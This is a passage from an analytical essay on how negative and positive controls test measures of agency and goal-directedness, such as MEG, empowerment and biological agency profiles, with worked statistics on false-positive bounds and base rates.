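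Negative controls can still show whether a necessary condition is useful. Having mass is necessary for being an animal, but it rules out hardly anything. Class III membership would be nearly as uninformative if filters, thermostats and memristors all reached it, even if every agent did too. The condition is useful because it excludes systems, and the thermostat is the paper's best-known exclusion. The thermostat's shifting classification is therefore more damaging than the memristor's high one.

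The memristor does matter for a stronger claim in the same paper, that adaptivity "can be regarded as a minimal expression of agency". If so, the adjusting memristor has minimal agency, and a critic can reasonably use it as a negative control. Kagan and colleagues would then have to accept that it has minimal agency or explain what else minimal agency requires.

### What a control has to share with the system

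The mismatch between the thermostat and the maze program shows why both need the same kinds of variable. Another experiment in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* shows that time span can matter just as much. Tsiokos compares two simulated systems with the same noise, costs and budgets, each of which can push an object left or right around a ring. In one, the effect of a push depends on a phase that changes from step to step, so pushing left then right can lead somewhere different from pushing right then left. In the other, the phase makes no difference.

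| Steps | Phase matters | Phase doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 bits | 1.05 bits |
| 2 | 1.66 bits | 1.12 bits |
| 3 | 1.63 bits | 1.10 bits |
| 4 | 1.69 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 5 | 1.66 bits | 1.07 bits |

A one-step test would make the systems look equally empowered. Testing the first system over one step and the second over two would rank them in the wrong order.

The estimation method has to match too. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure how much information a model's chosen actions share with later states. Unlike ordinary empowerment, this measure depends on the policy. Websites and conversations have too many possible states to count, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the score from recorded text.

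The estimate can be negative even though the true score can't. In a test where a model had to find a username and password and log in, typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to the approximation. If a researcher compared these estimates with a control whose score of zero was derived by hand, the control would rank above the invalid attempts only because the two scores were obtained differently. The control has to be scored with the same estimator, preferably on a similar amount of data.

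The choice of estimator can also create large errors. In a grid game where the same position could be worded in many ways, simple counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits because it treated each wording as a separate state. The trained estimator's typical error was 0.05 bits. A control with standard wording would not reveal this problem, even though the problem would still affect the score of the system under test.

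Song and colleagues also found something close to a false positive. In a simulated airline's customer service, larger versions of the Qwen2.5 model scored higher, from 0.59 to 0.74 bits, and did better at the task. In a simulated shop, where all the versions failed nearly every task, the smaller versions scored higher. They made up many kinds of invalid command and received many kinds of error message, so their actions shared a lot of information with what followed. A program that issued random invalid commands would be a good negative control, because it would produce a similar variety of commands and error messages without any competence.

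For a thermostat, feedback is the feature to keep. A researcher could record when a working thermostat switches its heater on and off during one day, then replay that sequence to the heater on another day. The replay has the same number of switches at the same intervals but does not respond to the room's temperature, so it is a matched control for feedback. The clock-driven device that Kagan and colleagues simulated would also work.

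Empowerment would give the thermostat and the playback the same score if both heater settings counted as available, since the heater and the room are the same. With comfort as the goal, MEG should score the playback lower than the thermostat if the weather on the two days differs enough. Together, these results would show which measure responds to feedback, which is why people argue about whether a thermostat is an agent, but they wouldn't settle that question.

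## When a control scores high, is the measure wrong or the intuition?

A thermostat gets the maximum MEG score for keeping a room comfortable. One researcher might conclude that MEG is faulty, and another that the thermostat pursues comfort. They disagree about what the score means, so they need other evidence to settle the question.

### Five responses to a high score

| Response | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
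|---|---|---|
| Correct the model or the estimator | Someone can identify the mistake without looking at the score | The same correction lowers the positive controls' scores |
| Add a condition to the measure | The condition also works on controls that played no part in its design | The condition excludes clear cases of agents |
| Use the scores only to rank systems | The order is right for many matched pairs | The control ties with a clear agent or beats it |
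| Narrow what the measure claims to measure | The score correctly predicts something about the device | The narrower claim no longer supports the intended use |
| Accept that the device has a little agency | Measures built on different principles agree | Devices that nobody would accept as agents score just as high |

The model that gives the outside clock a spurious bit of empowerment needs correcting, because the clock keeps running when the attendant goes home. The thermostat's MEG score contains no such mistake, since the switch controls the heater, the heater warms the room, and the calculation is exact.

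Kenton and colleagues add the condition that an agent must adapt when its actions start to have different effects. An installed thermostat fails this condition. Their reasons for it don't depend on thermostats, which counts in its favour. They argue that a formula like the one from Orseau and colleagues is based only on what a system actually does, so it can count an accidental success as evidence of a goal. The formula also works poorly when there are few possible behaviours, because a plain list of moves is then already as short as any description of a goal. But most finished programs also fail Kenton and colleagues' condition, so they can't serve as positive controls.

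Ranking can help people who agree on an order but not on a cut-off. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) sorts agency into levels and notes that researchers may differ on which level counts as agency. Philosophers who write about morality and free will, for example, usually mean the fourth level. However, ranking doesn't solve MEG's problem here, because MEG gives the thermostat the same score as a mouse that always finds the cheese.

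MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading MEG more narrowly, as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. The thermostat's score then means that the goal of comfort predicts its switching much better than guessing does, which is true. McGregor and colleagues take a similar approach to what they call "as-if" agency. They ask how closely a system's behaviour matches that of a rational agent, and leave open whether a true agent needs something more. They argue that a theory should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent, whether or not the thermostat lacks some important property.

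The narrower claim is also less useful. MacDermott and colleagues hope companies could use such a measure to track how goal-directed their language models are. A regulator who learns only that a goal predicts a model's behaviour better than guessing has learned less than the word "goal-directed" suggests.

The remaining option is to grant the thermostat a little agency, but its MEG score is too high to fit that reading. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) lists the thermostat in a table of what it calls functional agency, where its heating and cooling decisions are described as reactive and its only model of outcomes is the one implicit in its design. That reasonably describes a little agency, but the thermostat's score of 0.69 is the maximum, and a thermostat wired backwards gets the same score. Anyone who takes the score as a measure of agency has to accept both devices as complete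 agents. For MEG and the thermostat, narrowing the claim fits the evidence best.

### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a thermostat, or any other system, has agency depends on an observer's "reference frame", a set of four choices: where the system ends, which causal variables to consider, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. On goals, they point out that any behaviour fits some goal, so an observer needs a further principle to rule out the meaningless ones. They consider the choice of principle arbitrary, and conclude that whether a system meaningfully pursues a goal depends on that choice.

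The need for a principle is hard to dispute, but the claim that the choice is arbitrary can be challenged. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers could turn Dennett's test of usefulness into a principle for choosing frames. If one principle picks out goals that predict new behaviour and another does not, anyone who wants predictions has a reason to choose the first.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a "non-trivial" agent because a constant utility function, such as a reward of zero everywhere, would make everything count as an agent without predicting anything. A non-trivial agent's rule for acting must be among the best for its utility function in every context, and the rule must differ between at least two contexts. A rock fails because it follows the same rule in every context.

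As worded, the definition still admits some odd cases. Suppose damp air rusts a thermostat's switch so that the heater never comes on, while in dry air the thermostat works normally. Its rule then differs between the two contexts. If its utility function is constant, all rules are equally good, so this difference is enough to make the thermostat a non-trivial agent under the definition. This example is not in the paper, but it suggests that the definition also needs to limit the utility functions it allows.

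The term "reference frame" comes from physics. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100, the other passengers measure a speed of 5 and someone on the platform measures 105. Either observer can convert one figure into the other, so they don't disagree. Abel and colleagues offer no such conversion for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. Until someone supplies a conversion, we can't tell whether verdicts on a thermostat from two frames conflict or describe the same facts in different terms.

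Some verdicts don't change with the frame. A uniform random policy gets a MEG score of zero for every target, whereas a mouse that always turns left gets zero for one target and the maximum for another. A researcher could report the range of scores over all reasonable targets, and a narrow range would be better evidence than any single score. Agency also doesn't have to vary with the frame just because each of its components does. Under the definition Abel and colleagues use, an agent needs every component, so a system that lacks at least one in every reasonable frame is not an agent in any of them.

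### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not whether the system has goals. Part of their case is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, or any cheese, or just the protein, or it may want to keep the cheese from another animal.

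MEG can't distinguish such goals when they predict the same moves. If all the cheese in the grid is cheddar, a mouse that always reaches it scores 0.69 both for wanting cheese and for wanting cheddar. An experimenter can test the difference by putting cheddar on one side and brie on the other. If the mouse then chooses each equally often, its score for wanting cheddar falls to zero. There will always be further details to test, so nobody can state the mouse's goal with complete precision, but there may still be a fact about whether it is pursuing cheese at all.

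Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained a further classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear version of this classifier did better than chance. They argue that networks can realise the same goal in many ways, so their weights share no common trace of it.

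This experiment lacks a positive control. The weights determine everything a network does, so running each network on examples from both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned. The information is therefore likely to be in the weights, and the classifier may have failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely because both versions failed. To rule it out, they could have tested whether the same classifier could detect a property known to be in the weights.

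Their practical advice is milder than their conclusion. They accept measures of goal-directedness as tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather observe systems in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence, without first defining a goal. But measuring persistence, at least with Lee and McShea's formula, requires naming a goal first, so simulation still involves a choice of frame, though a less visible one.

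### Testing a measure within a stated frame

Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and so no longer an objective feature of anything. This is a drawback of the view, but Abel and colleagues could accept it. The classes that Kagan and colleagues propose also depend on the modeller's choices, since a thermostat can change class when the modeller relabels a state as part of a rule.

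A stronger reply is that a verdict can depend on a frame and still be right or wrong within it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Biehl and Virgo, describes such a test. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the system can't observe everything that matters. The researcher supplies a model of a device's internal workings and a POMDP with a goal. Anyone can then check whether the device's internal states behave like beliefs about the hidden facts, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs.

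A thermostat in a room that may be cold or warm illustrates the point, though the example is not from the paper. Its actions are the best available if the stated goal is a comfortable room, but not if the goal is the warmest possible room, because it turns the heater off when the room is warm. The researcher chose both goals but did not choose whether the thermostat's actions were the best available for each.

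A frame can also be chosen for good reasons. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos limits every claim to comparisons that use the same outputs, time spans and other settings. One experiment tests whether a rough description of a simulated system, which leaves out its internal damage, stays stable over time. After two steps, every label in the description failed the test if the system could not repair itself, and none failed if it could. Tsiokos chose two steps because the description includes a phase that alternates at every step, so after one step the labels would have failed whether or not the system could repair itself.

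A false positive within a stated frame counts against the combination of measure and frame. The researcher may then change the frame, but has to rescore all the controls, including the positive ones. Otherwise, anyone could rescue any measure by modelling each control in whatever way gives it a low score.

### How much do passed controls prove?

Suppose a measure passes five negative controls in a fixed frame. The result is encouraging, but we also want to know how often the measure would give a high score to other systems without agency. If its false-positive rate is f, it passes n independent controls with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

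f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Controls passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A measure that wrongly flags 45% of non-agents would still pass all five controls about one time in twenty, so passing all five puts a 95% upper bound of about 45% on the measure's false-positive rate. If a measure passes more than about thirty controls, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of controls.

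Even 45 per cent is optimistic for the usual controls. The formula assumes that they are a random sample of the systems the measure might be used on. In practice, researchers pick a rock, a pendulum and a thermostat because these appear in the philosophical literature, which the measure's designers had also read. A rock and a pendulum also have a lot in common, so passing both is weaker evidence than passing two unrelated controls.

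Some controls should not count because they were certain, or almost certain, to pass. MEG can't fail on a uniform random policy, and the double pendulum could hardly have failed its asymmetry test. If three of five controls are guaranteed to pass, only two provide evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 78 per cent. A computer could draw several hundred fixed policies at random, and testing them would give a much lower bound. But that bound would apply only to arbitrary policies in the environment tested, not to thermostats.

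*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) gives an example of the need for positive controls from a different field, AI code review. It tests automated scorers that judge whether a reported software defect is real. One scorer correctly rejected all 24 false reports, but it also marked all six genuine defects as unverified.

A better scorer rejected all 56 false reports and confirmed all six genuine ones. The six confirmations are weak evidence that it detects real defects, because they came from only three distinct claims, all made by the same AI model. If those claims count as three independent successes, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 37 per cent on its detection rate.

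### False alarms when agents are rare

A measure with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a researcher screens 1,000 systems, of which 10 are agents. The measure detects 90 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 systems.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Non-agents | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

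Of the 59 or so flagged systems, 9 are agents, so a flag is right about 15 per cent of the time. If half of the 1,000 systems were agents, the same measure would flag 450 of them and 25 non-agents, so a flag would be right 95 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the detection rate of any agency measure, or what share of systems are agents.

In the first case, at least half the flags would be right only if the false-positive rate were about 0.9 per cent or lower. Establishing that with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 330 independent controls with no false positives.

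A second measure could help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, about 8 agents and 2 or 3 non-agents would then pass both tests, so 77 per cent of the systems flagged by both would be agents. But agency measures are unlikely to err independently. If most of the false alarms are regulators that reliably bring about an outcome, two measures that both give high scores for reliable success will flag the same devices, and the second will remove almost none of the false alarms.

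### Tuning a measure to its controls

Suppose a thermostat scores high, and the researcher then adds a requirement to the measure that agents have memory. An on/off thermostat that responds only to the present temperature now scores zero. That score is no longer evidence for the measure, because the researcher chose the requirement to produce it.

Ferreira's verdict on the thermostat has the same problem. Earlier in the paper, Ferreira presents the thermostat as something that reacts without being an agent in the stronger sense, so the verdict shows only that the theory is consistent with its starting point.

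Modern thermostats are a better test of the new clause. Kagan and colleagues mention that they use proportional-integral-derivative control, which responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the speed at which the error is changing. The accumulated error is a form of memory, so modern thermostats satisfy the clause that excludes the simple thermostat. Few people who deny that the simple thermostat is an agent would change their minds about the modern one, so the clause probably doesn't capture their objection.

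A researcher who tries many clauses is likely to find one that passes the controls by luck. A clause that has nothing to do with agency and gives the right answer on any control half the time has a one in eight chance of passing three controls. If the researcher tries ten independent clauses like this, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one passes all three. That clause would still have only a one in eight chance of passing three new controls.

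The remedy is to hold some controls back, as machine-learning researchers do with test data. The researcher develops the measure on one set of controls, fixes the formula and any threshold, and then scores the reserved set once. If the result leads to another change, the reserved set has become part of the development set, and the next version needs new controls. Arbitrary policies are easy to replace, but everyone in the field already knows thermostats and rocks, so less familiar devices, such as the float valve in a toilet cistern, could take their place. The reserved set should also include positive controls, because every clause added to the measure can exclude real agents too.

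### Vesicles, slime mould and nervous systems

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) propose six metrics for biological agency and read them together as a profile. Their test is whether the profiles separate five kinds of system: artificial vesicles that grow and reproduce, the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, small "biobots" built from living cells, multicellular collectives, and nervous systems. The proposal doesn't depend on any one system scoring zero.

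They associate agency with three of the metrics jointly:

- **Semantic closure** is the share of a system's "interpreters" that it makes or maintains itself, weighted by their importance to its survival. An interpreter is a part that turns a signal into an effect.
- **Measurement–control complementarity** is the average of how much sensing helps to predict later action and how much action helps to predict later sensing.
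- **Anticipatory modulation** is how much better we can predict a system's actions when we know its internal variables as well as its surroundings and history.

A thermostat shows why López-Díaz and Gershenson want more than one metric. It could score well on complementarity, because the temperature and the switch affect each other. But its interpreter is a metal strip made in a factory, so its semantic closure is zero by their formula. They mention thermostats early on as a reason for rejecting simpler definitions of agency, so this zero has the same weakness as Ferreira's.

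The vesicles are a harder control. They persist, multiply and pass on variations, and López-Díaz and Gershenson describe them as "negative-control-like". Their complementarity may be above zero, but their semantic closure should be low and their anticipatory modulation weak. The metrics are too permissive if they rate the vesicles as strongly agentive, and too weak if they score living collectives that can reorganise themselves no differently from fixed regulators. The proposal names these failures in advance, which is a strength.

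The profiles are only expectations so far, because López-Díaz and Gershenson have not measured any of the five systems. They also give no thresholds for "strong" or "weak", and they leave the researcher to choose the interpreters, their weights and the time lags. They do ask researchers to fix several of these choices beforehand, which would limit reinterpretation. In any case, a count of different proteins could also distinguish a vesicle from a nervous system.

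Their suggestion for the slime mould comes closer to a matched control. Rhythmic changes in calcium may help the mould coordinate its movements. An experimenter could disrupt the rhythm in some slime moulds and do a similar amount of general damage to others, while leaving the chemical signals in their surroundings intact. If the rhythm carries information that guides future action, the first group should lose more of its ability to adapt than the second.
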